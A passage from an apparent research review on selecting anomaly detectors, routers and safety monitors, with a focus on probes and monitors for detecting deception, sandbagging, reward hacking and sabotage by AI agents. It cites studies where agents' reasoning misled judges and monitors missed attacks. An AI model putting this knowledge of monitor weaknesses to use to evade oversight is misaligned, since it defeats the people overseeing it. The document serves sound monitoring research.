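Isolation forest is a standard algorithm that splits the data at random and treats points as suspicious if they take few splits to isolate. It was the best of the eight algorithms on average, so it serves as the best fixed detector here. None of the strategies that judge models one at a time did significantly better than a random pick. The consensus strategies did, but none was significantly better than isolation forest. ModelCentrality's lead of 0.005 also comes from the best of its three versions, which Ma and colleagues could identify only from the results.

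They conclude that none of the strategies would be useful in practice, since nobody would run 297 models to match one detector that needs little compute. The comparison even somewhat favored the strategies, because the Xie–Beni index split the scores using the true number of outliers, which a deployer would not know.

Consensus has a further problem when many candidates resemble one another. Isolation forests made up 81 of the 297 models, which may be one reason the consensus strategies performed so much like isolation forest. Similarly, six of the deception-type probes described earlier score responses in nearly the same way, so a consensus rule would tend to pick one of them whether or not they are good. If most probes wrongly score disobedience as lying, the rule will favour a probe that does the same.

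The gain from a perfect choice is less clear. Ma and colleagues note that some other algorithm beat isolation forest on 28 of the 39 datasets, but this count alone is no evidence that different datasets need different algorithms. If all eight algorithms were equally good, one of the other seven would come first on about 34 datasets.

Later internal scores have mostly refined the idea of consensus. Idan (2024), in *Towards Unsupervised Validation of Anomaly-Detection Models*, looks for a group of detectors that agree on the strongest outliers but disagree on the exact order of ordinary points. The group's combined score beat the average detector on ten datasets. This is a weak test, because the consensus strategies of 2021 also beat a random pick but only matched isolation forest. Idan also changed the definition of an ordinary point after poor results on some datasets, so the method had already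 been adjusted to known outcomes. *Towards Automated Self-Supervised Learning for Truly Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection* (2025) warns that IREOS and the clustering indices still require heavy computation on large datasets.

### MetaOD: predicting performance from past datasets

*Automating Outlier Detection via Meta-Learning* (Zhao, Rossi and Akoglu, 2020) introduced MetaOD, which chooses a detector for a new dataset much as a film service recommends films to a new customer. The customer has not rated anything, but the service can use their age, their location and what similar people liked. MetaOD works in five steps.

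1. Run all candidate models on past datasets that have labels, and enter their average precision in a table P with one row per dataset and one column per model.
2. Compute features of each dataset without using labels. Some are statistics such as variance and skewness. Others come from running four fast detectors on the data, for instance how unbalanced the trees of an isolation forest are.
3. Find a short list of numbers U_i for each dataset and V_j for each model, so that the product U_i · V_j ranks the models on each dataset in nearly the right order. The training objective gives most weight to the top of the ranking.
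4. Train a random forest to predict U_i from the features of dataset i.
5. For a new dataset, compute the features, predict its U, multiply by every V_j, and take the model with the highest result.

MetaOD chose among 302 models in tests on two collections of datasets. The first collection has 100 datasets, with five similar samples drawn from each of 20 sources. When MetaOD chose a model for one sample, its training data included the other four from the same source. The second has 62 datasets from public repositories, and MetaOD trained on 61 of them to choose a model for the remaining one.

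| Choice | 100 datasets, close relatives in training | 62 datasets, mostly unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.154 | 0.320 |
| Best fixed model on the training datasets | 0.152 | 0.314 |
| Best model for the nearest group of past datasets | 0.166 | 0.289 |
| Best model on the single most similar dataset | 0.194 | 0.270 |
| MetaOD | 0.204 | 0.338 |

When the training data included close relatives of the test dataset, MetaOD gained 0.051 over the best fixed model. Zhao and colleagues compare it with an "empirical upper bound" of 0.205, the result of using the best model from a dataset's relatives. An oracle that chose the best model for each dataset would exceed that bound, since even the fourth-best model on each dataset averaged 0.219. MetaOD therefore closed at most 77% of the gap between the best fixed model and the oracle. Copying the best model from the most similar past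 dataset is much simpler and was not significantly worse than MetaOD.

On the mostly unrelated datasets, the gain over the best fixed model fell to 0.025. MetaOD was still significantly better than the best fixed model, but not than isolation forest. The 58th-best model on each dataset averaged 0.351, so MetaOD closed less than 65% of the gap to the oracle, and probably far less, because on every dataset 57 models did better than that reference. The two simple rules that rely on similar datasets now did worse than the best fixed model. (The figure of 0.270 is doubtful. One of the results behind it is 0.051 on a dataset with 35% outliers, where even the worst possible ranking would get about 0.20.)

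Even this collection contained some related datasets. The Pima diabetes data and the Glass data each appear twice, from two repositories, with the same number of points and the same share of outliers.

In both collections, the model with the best average on the training datasets, chosen from 302 candidates, did slightly worse than plain isolation forest, a sensible default.

### ELECT: comparing datasets by which detectors work

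MetaOD's features mostly describe normal data, because nearly all the points in a dataset are normal. Two datasets with the same normal data but different outliers therefore have similar features, though they may need different detectors. People who deploy safety monitors have the same problem, because they can learn little from statistics of ordinary traffic about the kind of deception that might later appear in it.

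Zhao, Zhang and Akoglu (2022), in *Toward Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection*, tried to avoid this with a method called ELECT, which treats two datasets as similar if the same models do well on both. The models' performance on a new dataset is unknown, so ELECT estimates it from internal scores.

1. On past datasets, train a regression that takes the internal scores of two models, including ModelCentrality, and predicts the difference in their average precision.
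2. Run seven models on the new dataset and predict the differences between them.
3. Compare these predictions with the true differences on each past dataset, and find the five most similar datasets.
4. Run one more model, favouring models whose performance on those five datasets is high or varies a lot. Update the predictions and the list of similar datasets.
5. Repeat for up to 50 rounds, then take the model with the best average on the five most similar datasets. It can be any of the 297 candidates, including those that ELECT never ran on the new data.

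The similarity between two datasets is based on comparing every pair of models on both. If one model leads the other by 0.10 on the first dataset and by 0.05 on the second, the pair contributes 0.5. If it instead trails by 0.05 on the second, the pair contributes −0.5. The similarity is the sum of these contributions divided by the sum of their absolute values, so it lies between −1 and 1. Among 39 public datasets, the median similarity was only 0.10, so good performance on one dataset was weak evidence of good performance on another.

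On those 39 datasets, the model that ELECT chose ranked 90th out of 297 on average. MetaOD's choice ranked 99th, a random pick would average 149th, and an oracle would always rank first. ELECT was significantly better than the best fixed model, but it was not significantly better than MetaOD or two of the consensus scores that ELECT uses as inputs. Zhao and colleagues also write that ELECT consistently chooses from the top 18.5% of models. They base this on finding no significant difference between ELECT and the 55th-best model, which is weaker evidence than the average rank of 90. They report ranks because average precision varies so much between datasets, and the gap closed cannot be calculated from ranks.

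In a second test, the researchers inserted three types of artificial outliers into each of ten datasets. ELECT's choices ranked 55th on average, while every method based on dataset features, including MetaOD, averaged worse than 130th, not much better than a random pick. The test was designed to expose this weakness in feature-based methods. The result supports the objection to relying on features of normal data, but the test also favored ELECT, because the training data for each new dataset included nine others with the same type of outlier.

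Researchers can also train one general detector on past datasets, which removes the need to choose. *UniOD* (2025) takes this approach, with mixed results. On a dataset of donations it reached an AUC of 0.891, against 0.864 for the best of four standard detectors. On a thyroid dataset it got 0.688, while all four standard detectors got at least 0.791.

### Selectors for out-of-distribution detectors

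An out-of-distribution detector flags inputs that differ from the data a model was trained on. *MetaOOD* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied meta-learning to the choice among 11 of these detectors, mostly for images. It also starts from a table of past results, but it replaces the dataset features with text descriptions. One reads, in part, "Contains images of 10 types of objects, including airplanes, cars, birds". A language model turns descriptions of the datasets and detectors into lists of numbers, which a regression uses to predict how well each detector will do on each dataset.

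A safety team could do something close to what MetaOOD does, since it may have only a paragraph about a threat and a paragraph about each monitor. The method needs a description of the unusual inputs as well as the normal ones, so the team must know what it is looking for. On 24 pairs of normal and test data, MetaOOD had a significantly better average rank than 11 other ways of choosing a detector. Average rank doesn't show how much accuracy the method gained over the best fixed detector or how far it stayed below the oracle.

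*SABRE* (Wisell and Sekeh, 2026) uses a language model to choose among nine detectors. For each image, the model reads a one-line description of every detector and the scores so far, and runs up to three. A second language model summarises the evidence. A third component measures each detector's AUC on labelled examples from the new domain and weights it by max(0, 2 × AUC − 1), so a detector at or below chance gets zero weight.

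SABRE therefore depends on labels, but the researchers also tested it without them. On a dataset of colorectal tissue, the language model that chose from descriptions and scores got an AUC of 0.474, slightly worse than guessing. Averaging all nine detectors equally got 0.686. The model's choices hurt performance because several detectors that work on ordinary photographs give familiar types of tissue higher suspicion scores than the unfamiliar types they should flag, and their descriptions did not mention this.

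With 150 labelled examples, the AUC rose to 0.763, compared with 0.799 for the best single detector. Choosing detectors at random and applying the same weights gave 0.766, so the improvement came from measuring the detectors, and the language model's choices added nothing. Even 50 labels were enough here because the detectors differed so widely.

Wisell and Sekeh argue that no fixed detector is reliable across domains, but their own results support a weaker claim. The AUCs below are for their main image model, averaged for each detector over the four photograph datasets and three tissue datasets.

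| Choice | Photographs | Tissue | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy (uses the classifier's confidence) | 0.989 | 0.542 | 0.798 |
| Mahalanobis (uses distance from normal data) | 0.954 | 0.680 | 0.836 |
| Oracle selection | 0.989 | 0.682 | 0.857 |

The Mahalanobis detector is never more than 0.054 below the best detector, and its average is 0.021 below the oracle's. SABRE stayed within about 0.01 of the best detector on photographs and averaged 0.640 on tissue, for an overall average of about 0.83 to 0.84. The comparison is rough because the table uses a different split of the data, but SABRE seems to have gained almost nothing over the best fixed detector, except that the deployer does not have to know which detector that is.

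### Choosing parts of a probe by description

The closest test on deception comes from Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They chose which parts of a model's activations a probe may use, rather than choosing among whole detectors.

The researchers trained probes for Llama 3.1 8B on 231 role-playing responses and tested them on other kinds of deception. They kept the first 100 principal components of the activations, which are the directions in which the activations vary most. For each component, they gave GPT-5-mini the eight training examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. It described the contrast and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component got more than 6. The researchers ran the rating twice, kept the 19 that got a 6 both times, and trained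 a new probe on those alone.

As an upper reference, they used labels from the target dataset to search for the components that worked best on it. They scored the result on target examples not used in the search, which avoids the simplest form of the winner's curse.

| Target | Ordinary probe | Components chosen by description | Target-guided search | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on insider trading | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 | 78% |
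| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 | 25% |

Since the ordinary probe is the default, the last column shows how much of the gain over it remains when the detector must be chosen before the results are known. Averaging the two targets' AUCs before calculating this share gives 51%. On a third target, where the model denies insider trading, the ordinary probe already reached an AUC of 0.874, which left little to gain.

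This is the best result so far for choosing from descriptions in deception detection, but it does not show that anyone can match a detector to a threat. GPT-5-mini was given no information about the three targets, and the researchers used the same 19 components for all of them, so the method produced one better fixed probe. Of the four parts of an oracle gain, this result belongs with the better fixed detector, not with the predictable differences between scenarios. The earlier tests of matching by deception type on synthetic data concern those differences more directly.

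The ratings also missed some useful components. One separates talk of medical leave from talk of project status. GPT-5-mini gave it a 3, judging it too specific to the training examples, but the target-guided search chose it for both insider trading and sandbagging. Of the five components that the search chose for more than one target, three had the top rating. If 19 of the 100 components have that rating, five chosen at random would include at least three of them about 5% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the ratings work.

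Yoo and Skapars compared their 19 components with the 19 that vary most and with the 81 left over, and their 19 did better on all three targets. A comparison with many random sets of 19 would be more informative, because a probe with fewer components is less able to fit quirks of the role-playing data.

### Leave-one-scenario-out in the running example

A fair test of a selection rule must use scenarios that weren't used to build it. In leave-one-scenario-out, the researcher hides the results of one scenario, builds the rule from the others, applies it to the hidden one, and repeats this for every scenario. The simplest rule, "use the detector with the best average so far", fails completely in the running example with detectors A, B and D.

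| Hidden scenario | A on the other three | B on the other three | Pick | AUC of the pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0.703 | 0.753 | B | 0.62 |
| S2 | 0.720 | 0.740 | B | 0.66 |
| S3 | 0.770 | 0.687 | A | 0.65 |
| S4 | 0.767 | 0.700 | A | 0.66 |

The mean is 0.6475, below the 0.70 of the default D, and the surviving share is −47%. The rule picks the worse of A and B every time. Hiding a scenario where A is much better removes the strongest evidence for A, so B looks better on the rest. A leads B by 0.23, 0.14, −0.17 and −0.12 in the four scenarios, 0.08 in total. The rule picks A only if its total lead over the other three scenarios is positive, and hiding S1 or S2 makes that total negative.

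This effect shrinks as the number of scenarios grows. With three scenarios of each kind, A's total lead would be 0.24, and hiding any single scenario would not reverse it. The rule would pick A every time and score 0.74. But if the next deployment will bring a new kind of scenario, the researcher has to hide all three scenarios of the same kind together, and the score is 0.6475 again.

Suppose descriptions are available and, as in the earlier split of the oracle gain, only S3 stands out. Someone who understands the detectors decides in advance to use B for scenarios like S3 and A for the others. This is the rule with its one mistake in S4, and it averages 0.7825, a surviving share of 73%. Tossing a coin between A and B would average 0.73, a surviving share of 27%, so nearly two thirds of the rule's gain over D comes from the description.

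A rule that has to learn the matching from past results cannot do this. If it uses the detector that did best on past scenarios with similar descriptions, it picks A for S1, S2 and S4. When S3 is hidden, no similar scenario remains, so the rule picks the detector with the best overall average, which is also A. It scores 0.74, or 36%. Gaining the remaining 0.0425 requires understanding why B suits scenarios like S3, which the past results do not show.

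Four scenarios are also too few to confirm that the person had this understanding. Someone guessing between A and B would get at least three of the four right 31% of the time.

### Why more transcripts do not help

A selection rule learns from pairs, each consisting of a scenario and the detector that did best on it. A scenario with 10,000 transcripts supplies one pair, and so does a scenario with 100. The extra transcripts only make it more certain which detector did best.

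In the running example, adding transcripts to the same four scenarios would barely reduce the uncertainty in A's average lead over B. The lead varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.195, so its average over four scenarios has a standard error of 0.098. If each scenario has 100 bad and 100 good transcripts, and the errors of the two AUCs have a correlation of 0.5, an unlimited number of transcripts would lower the standard error only to 0.096. Spreading the same 400 bad and 400 good transcripts over 40 scenarios would lower it to about 0.035, provided that the scenarios were independent and varied as much as the original four.

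Matching rules need even more scenarios, because many false explanations can fit a few scenarios. Suppose A wins in some scenarios and B in the others, and a researcher looks for a yes-or-no feature that separates the two groups, such as "the model has a role to play". An irrelevant feature whose values are as random as coin tosses still separates n scenarios perfectly with probability 2^(1−n).

| Scenarios | Chance that at least one of 20 features fits | Chance that at least one of 200 features fits |
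|---|---|---|
| 4 | 93% | nearly 100% |
| 6 | 47% | nearly 100% |
| 10 | 4% | 32% |
| 20 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Five of the ten deception datasets discussed earlier come from one benchmark. If these five count as one scenario, the row for six scenarios applies, and a researcher with 20 candidate features has an even chance of finding one that explains the results perfectly by coincidence. Text embeddings of the kind MetaOOD uses typically contain hundreds of numbers, which gives the researcher many more candidates. Writing down a rule before seeing the results avoids this problem, but the rule still needs to be tested on new scenarios.

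Varied scenarios matter because similar ones add little information about which detector to choose. In Wisell and Sekeh's results, a deployer who had seen only the four photograph datasets would choose Energy, which is nearly perfect on all of them but has an average AUC of 0.542 on tissue. More photographs would not change that choice. Leaving out one dataset at a time and choosing from the rest works better on tissue, because other tissue datasets usually remain. The rule then picks Mahalanobis for six of the seven datasets. For the seventh, the colorectal tissue on which SABRE had the most to gain, it picks Energy and gets 0.436. Its average across all seven is 0.785, which is lower than the average from using Energy everywhere.

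## Choosing a detector for each input

A deployer can also choose a detector for each input as it arrives, which is called routing. A router reads each transcript and decides which detector should score it. Routing eases the shortage of examples that limits choosing a detector by scenario, because every labelled transcript shows which detectors got it right. A log of 10,000 labelled transcripts gives the router 10,000 examples, though they may all come from a few scenarios.

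Most of the evidence is about a related problem, choosing which of several language models should answer each question. Companies do this mainly to save money, by sending easy questions to cheaper models.

### What a router can gain

The three gains that Shihab and colleagues distinguish can be written with the following notation. R_m is 1 if detector m classifies an input correctly and 0 otherwise. Z is the information available to the router before it chooses a detector, b is a fixed detector chosen on separate data, and E is an average over inputs.

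outcome-oracle gain = E[max_m R_m] − max_m E[R_m]

best gain from signal Z = E[max_m E(R_m | Z)] − max_m E[R_m]

trained router's gain = E[R_π(Z)] − E[R_b]

The first line counts an input as correct if any detector gets it right. The second uses the detector with the best average result for each value of the signal. The third measures an actual router, π, on data it was not trained on. If b is the best fixed detector, the third gain cannot exceed the second, and it can be negative.

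Suppose two detectors, A and B, judge 50 coding transcripts and 50 chat transcripts, and the router sees only which type it has.

| Case | Transcripts | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coding | 21 | 14 | 10 | 5 |
| 1 | Chat | 19 | 16 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | Coding | 20 | 28 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | Chat | 20 | 2 | 20 | 8 |

In both cases, A is right on 70 transcripts, B on 60 and at least one of them on 90, so the oracle gain is 20 points. In case 1, A does better than B on both types, so the best rule is to use A everywhere and the gain from the signal is zero. In case 2, using A for coding and B for chat gets 88 right, a gain of 18 points. The oracle gain is the same in both cases, so a deployer can't use it to tell which case applies.

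In case 1, a trained router cannot do better than always using A. If a small training sample leads it to send chat transcripts to B, it gains the 10 that only B gets right but loses the 16 that only A gets right, and ends with 64 correct. Shihab and colleagues found this pattern in a pilot with four language models, where a router that took the most confident model's answer gained 10% of school mathematics questions but lost 13%.

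### Language-model routers recover little of the gap

In their main experiment, Shihab and colleagues used eight small language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They compared the best fixed model for each benchmark with 12 routers that read only the question. The entries are percentages of correct answers, except in the last column.

| Benchmark | Best fixed model | Best router | Oracle | Share of oracle gain recovered |
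|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 87.3 | 88.7 | 97.0 | 14.4% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 65.7 | 68.3 | 93.7 | 9.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 66.0 | 67.5 | 86.0 | 7.5% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 60.7 | 63.0 | 91.3 | 7.6% |

The oracle gains range from 9.7 to 30.7 points. Over all 1,100 questions, the oracle got 245 more right than the fixed models, and the best router got 22 more. Some of those 22 may be due to luck, because the researchers picked the best router by its test results, and the confidence intervals for the gain include zero.

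Part of the oracle gain probably came from lucky guesses, which no router could have predicted. Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice tests with four options, and the weakest model got 24% on ARC-Challenge, about the 25% expected from guessing. Eight models that guessed independently would include at least one right answer 90% of the time. Repeating the runs would not reveal these lucky guesses, because a model can give the same answer every time.

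Larger studies find a similar limit. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 routers on five benchmarks. Even the best configurations scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle, while the five leading methods differed by only 0.22 points on average. One of these five, also among the simplest, looks up the most similar past questions and picks the model that did best on them.

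The routers had mostly learned which models are good in general. On questions that few models could answer, they kept choosing the models that were strongest overall, although the models that got those questions right were spread across the pool. These questions made up 9% to 43% of each benchmark but accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap to the oracle. Two leading routers could disagree on as many as 70% of the questions and still have almost the same accuracy, because each got right about as many of the questions the other missed.

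Random variation in the models' answers explains little of the gap. When Lu and colleagues counted a model as correct only if most of ten answers were right, about 93% of the gap remained on the benchmark they checked. With 13 times as many training questions, a larger text encoder and fine-tuning, eight routers improved by only 1.24 points on average and remained 13.27 points below the oracle. The simple lookup method matched their average without fine-tuning.

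Lu and colleagues suggest that routers may need the start of each model's answer as input, because the question alone is not enough to predict which model will fail. Shihab and colleagues tested a version of this with selectors that had every model's answer or confidence before choosing. The best selector got 89.3% on ARC-Challenge, slightly more than the best ordinary router. On GSM8K, no selector got more than 63.5%, below the 66.0% of the best fixed model.

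### How much of the gap is task type

If routing depends mainly on task type, a fixed table matching each type to a model could replace the router. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, tested this with 14 models and 294 questions. The questions covered seven task types, including coding, mathematics and tool use, in Korean, English and Hindi. Lee ran everything twice and counted an answer as correct only if it was right both times.

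| Choice | Correct answers out of 294 |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 245 |
| Best model for each task type | 266 |
| Best model for each task type and language | 268 |
| Oracle | 274 |

A table with one model per task type closed 21 questions of the 29-question gap between the best single model and the oracle, or 72%. Seven of the remaining eight were coding questions. A slightly different table, which took costs into account, got 262 questions right for $3.33 per run, compared with $7.69 for the best single model.

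Lee chose the models and scored the tables on the same questions, so some of the 21-question gain may be due to chance. Each task type has only 42 questions. If all 14 models were equally accurate and their errors had a correlation of 0.5, picking the best one for each type would still appear to beat the best single model by about 13 questions. Real differences between the models usually lower this figure, but it is uncertain how much of the gain would remain on new questions. Each task type also came from a single dataset, so the table may reflect quirks of those seven datasets.

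Task type matters less in other results. Shihab and colleagues quote averages from LLMRouterBench, a benchmark of 33 models and 21 datasets. The best single model scores 68.0%, the best router 71.9% and the oracle 91.6%. Choosing the best model for each dataset in hindsight scores 73.1%, which is 22% of the oracle's gain over the best single model. Lu and colleagues found that routers stay far below the oracle even within a single domain such as mathematics.

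These results agree more on how much routers gain than on what makes up the rest of the gap. On LLMRouterBench, the best router gained 3.9 points, while choosing in hindsight for each dataset gained 5.1. A deployer who knows which tasks an AI system performs could get a similar benefit by installing one detector for each task type, without training a router, but would still need labelled results for every type.

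### Why selectors for solvers do better

Selectors for combinatorial problems, such as deciding whether a logical formula can be true, have closed far more of the gap between the best fixed solver and the oracle. In the two competitions that Lindauer and colleagues describe, the best system closed about 67% of the gap in running time in 2015 and 62% in 2017. Results varied widely across datasets.

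| Dataset | Oracle's advantage over best fixed solver | Gap closed by median system | Gap closed by best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT11-RAND (random formulas) | 66 times as fast | 92% | 96% |
| PROTEUS-2014 (constraint problems) | 413 times as fast | 84% | 95% |
| SAT12-RAND (random formulas) | 12 times as fast | 0% | 23% |
| SAT11-INDU (industrial formulas) | 22 times as fast | 0% | 13% |
| OPENML-WEKA-2017 (learning algorithms) | 1.02 times the score | 0% | 22% |

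The last column shows the best system for each dataset, chosen after the results were known, so the median is a better guide to what a user could expect.

Differences in the size of the gain per input explain much of the contrast with language models. The competitions counted an unsolved problem as ten times the time limit, so a few failures can dominate the average. Suppose the limit is 5,000 seconds and the best fixed solver fails on 10 of 100 formulas, each of which another solver finishes in 100 seconds. On the other 90, a perfect choice would save 20 seconds each. A selector that switches solvers correctly on only the ten hard formulas closes 99.6% of the gap. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, each corrected answer adds the same amount, so a router must choose correctly on most of the questions where switching helps to close most of the gap.

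Solver selectors also have informative features to work with. A selector for logical formulas can use more than 100 measurements, such as the number of variables and constraints, to help predict which solver will struggle. *Revisiting SATZilla Features in 2024* (Shavit and Hoos, 2024) updated a standard set of features and closed up to 15 times as much of the gap on recent formulas, though a ratio that large may partly reflect a very low starting point. *GraphBench* (2025) reports that only one type of selector using hand-made features closed any of the gap on formulas from recent competitions, while neural networks that read the formula as a graph did better.

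A solver's failure is also visible, whereas a detector that wrongly passes a transcript gives no sign of having failed. If a solver has not finished after ten seconds, the system can try another one, and most entries in 2017 used such schedules when the goal was speed.

Randomness lowers the share that selectors can recover, and Lindauer and colleagues blame it for the poor results on SAT12-RAND, the noisy dataset mentioned earlier. Randomness doesn't fully explain those results, because systems did very well on SAT11-RAND, which also consists of random formulas. Luck can also raise a selector's score. The 2017 winner closed about 97.5% of the gap on one scheduling and planning dataset, but when Lindauer and colleagues reran it with 1,500 random seeds, fewer than 1% of the runs did as well. With its median result there, it would have finished third overall.

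Of these datasets, OPENML-WEKA-2017 most resembles detector selection, because the task is to choose a learning algorithm for a dataset from the dataset's simple characteristics. The possible gain was only 2%, and six of the eight systems did about as well as the best fixed algorithm or worse. Lindauer and colleagues then tested a simple selector on 100 random splits. It achieved no more than 10% of the possible gain on half of the splits and did worse than the best fixed algorithm on 18.

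Some published results for solvers also involve a choice made after the scores were known. In *Graph Neural Network-based Algorithm Selection for the Traveling Salesman Problem*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to choose among five solvers that look for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. They trained 14 versions with different objectives and, as they acknowledge, chose one by its test results. With ten seconds per problem, the chosen version closed 73.3% of the gap on 300 test problems. The median version closed 32%, and two versions did worse than the best fixed solver. With 60 seconds per problem, the chosen version came last, with −59%. The version that led at 60 seconds closed 66% of the gap there, but only 10% at ten seconds.

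A two-step selector, which first picks a family of algorithms and then a member of that family, can also contain a hidden oracle. Zhang, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *Partition Scores Are Not System Scores*, examine studies that credit such a selector with the score of the best member of the chosen family. On PROTEUS-2014, a two-step selector appeared to beat a one-step selector by 33 points on a 100-point scale, but the advantage shrank to 20 points when a trained selector also had to pick the member. The apparent winner changed in four of ten such comparisons across five benchmarks. A researcher would make the same error by routing transcripts to "a probe" or "a language-model judge" and then reporting the best probe's score.

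### Routing between monitors

Monitors for AI agents resemble language models more than solvers in that they give no sign when they are wrong, and no known feature of a transcript predicts which monitor will misjudge it. A deployer does know the monitor's underlying model and the kind of task.

*No One Monitor Fits All* compares five monitoring strategies, including interrogation and debate, with five monitor models on two types of task. GPT-5 needed only to read the transcript directly. GPT-4o's AUC rose by 0.31 with blind debate, in which the judge sees the debaters' arguments but not the transcript. Blind debate was the best fixed strategy, with the highest average over all the models, but a deployer using GPT-5 would have had no reason to use it. The comparison supports choosing a strategy once for each installation, by looking up the right one for the model and task. It does not test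 a router that chooses a strategy for each transcript.

More information did not always help the judges. On tasks where agents exploited flaws in how their work was scored, the agents' reasoning sometimes misled the judges. *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* also reports that monitors often did better when they saw less of an agent's reasoning and actions.

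The opposite happened in a small test that a researcher published on a personal blog in May 2026. It used 130 episodes from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out office and travel tasks. One monitor read the agent's actions, and the other read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. A language model labelled each attack as subtle or obvious, and an idealised router used these labels to send subtle attacks to the chain-of-thought monitor and obvious ones to the action monitor.

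| Choice | AUC |
|---|---|
| Action monitor | 0.799 |
| Chain-of-thought monitor | 0.998 |
| Fixed weighted average of both | 0.988 |
| Routing by true attack type | 0.984 |

The labels could not help a router because the chain-of-thought monitor did at least as well on both types of attack. It did better on all 42 subtle attacks and on 20 of the 28 obvious ones, and tied on the other eight. This is case 1 of the earlier example, with even less to gain from routing. The test provides little evidence about harder settings, since no router could improve much on an AUC of 0.998.

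When monitors make different mistakes, a deployer may be able to run several and combine their scores instead of choosing one. *Ensemble Monitoring for AI Control* reports on 12 monitors built from GPT-4.1-mini, which looked for code that passed ordinary tests but failed on specially chosen inputs. The best group of three different monitors improved detection 2.4 times as much as a group of three identical ones, which controls for the benefit of retries. Combining is especially attractive for probes, because several can use the same activations with little extra computation.

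### Pooling scores from different detectors

A router can lower the overall AUC even if it always picks a detector that works perfectly on the input. Suppose it sends coding transcripts to detector A and chat transcripts to detector B.

| Transcript | Detector | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|
| Bad coding transcript | A | 0.9 |
| Good coding transcript | A | 0.6 |
| Bad chat transcript | B | 0.4 |
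| Good chat transcript | B | 0.1 |

Each detector ranks its own two transcripts correctly and has an AUC of 1. But the bad chat transcript scores lower than the good coding transcript, so only three of the four bad-good pairs in the pooled data are in the right order, and the AUC falls to 0.75. A single alarm threshold would have the same problem. At 0.5, it would flag the good coding transcript and miss the bad chat transcript.

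One remedy is to replace each score with the share of known good transcripts on the same route that score lower. The new scores of good transcripts are then spread evenly between 0 and 1 on both routes, so a threshold of 0.99 flags about 1% of them on each. This requires enough good transcripts on every route, but no bad ones.

Different scales can also raise the AUC misleadingly. If most of B's transcripts are bad and B tends to give high scores, the pooled AUC rises even if B cannot tell good from bad, because the routing decision itself acts as a detector. Harmless episodes have no attack type, so routing by true attack type requires a separate choice of which monitor scores them, and this choice can change the AUC. In the AgentDojo test, mismatched scales may account for part of the drop from 0.998 to 0.984, along with the action monitor's weaker ranking.

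An oracle that picks a detector separately for every transcript is even more misleading when the measure is AUC, because it can take the highest score for each bad transcript and the lowest for each good one. Suppose two detectors assign independent random scores. A bad transcript then ranks below a good one only if both of its scores are lower than both of the good transcript's scores, which happens one time in six. The oracle's AUC is therefore 0.83, although neither detector can distinguish bad transcripts from good ones. With three such detectors, it is 0.95.

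### Checks to run before building a router

A team that has labelled transcripts and scores from two or more detectors can test whether routing is promising without rerunning the detectors.

1. Count what each detector adds. Set the thresholds so that every detector flags the same share of good transcripts, such as 1%. Then count the bad transcripts that the best detector misses and another one catches. If there are none, sending transcripts elsewhere cannot catch more at these thresholds.
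2. Compare the detectors within groups that a router could recognise, such as task types or the tools an agent used. If the same detector leads in every group, a rule based on those groups has little to gain. A finer division might still help.
3. Test a lookup table. On half of the transcripts, find the best detector for each group and the best one overall. Put the scores on a common scale, then compare the two choices on the other half.
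4. Test a weighted average of the detectors in the same way, choosing the weights on one half and scoring on the other. If it does as well as the table and running every detector is affordable, a router is unnecessary.
5. Only then try a router that reads the transcript, starting with the lookup of similar past examples that did so well in the study by Lu and colleagues. Hold out whole scenarios, and count rescues and losses separately.

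The earlier warning about near-copies shared between training and test data also applies to routers. *The Pitfalls of Benchmarking in Algorithm Selection* (Petelin and Cenikj, 2025) criticises data splits with this problem in research on choosing optimisation algorithms.

The team should also check whether the gain is larger than the variation between identical runs. In Lee's experiment, 5.37% of the individual scores changed between two runs with the same settings. If a detector's output varies like this, a router that corrects two or three transcripts out of 100 may be ahead only because of that variation. In a small log, a gain of that size can also be due to chance even when the detectors are deterministic. The blog post on AgentDojo estimates that its 130 episodes were too few to detect AUC differences below 0.02 reliably, and that ruling out such differences would take at least 400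 episodes.

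## Confidence intervals after the best detector has been picked

Suppose a deployer compares 16 candidate detectors with the default on 100 bad and 100 good transcripts, and the best candidate leads the default by 0.10 in AUC. If the true AUCs are near 0.7 and the errors of any two detectors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of that difference is 0.037. An ordinary 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 0.073, to each side, from 0.027 to 0.173. This seems to show that the candidate is better than the default.

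That conclusion is too strong, because the same data were used to pick the candidate and to measure its lead. Selective inference is the branch of statistics that covers confidence intervals and tests computed after such a choice.

### Why the ordinary interval fails

An ordinary 95% interval misses the true value in 5% of repeated experiments if the researcher chose which detector to report before seeing the results. Here the researcher reports whichever candidate scored highest, often partly because random error raised its score.

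If all 16 candidates were exactly as good as the default, the 95% interval for a candidate named in advance would exclude zero, the true difference, 5% of the time. The interval for the winner excludes zero whenever the largest of the 16 errors exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens about 19% of the time. This would rise to 33% if the errors were independent, but all 16 differences share the default's error. The winner's 95% interval therefore contains the true value only about 81% of the time.

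Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, found a similar failure in simulations based on JOBSTART, a job-training experiment at 13 sites in the United States. With realistic differences between sites, the ordinary interval for the best-looking site contained the true effect less than 82% of the time. More data helps only when it separates the best option from the next best, so a large experiment has the same problem as a small one when the top options are nearly tied.

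### Choosing on one half and estimating on the other

The split into halves A and B described earlier also gives a valid interval. If x is the winner's lead over the default on half B, the interval is

x ± 1.96 × √2 × s

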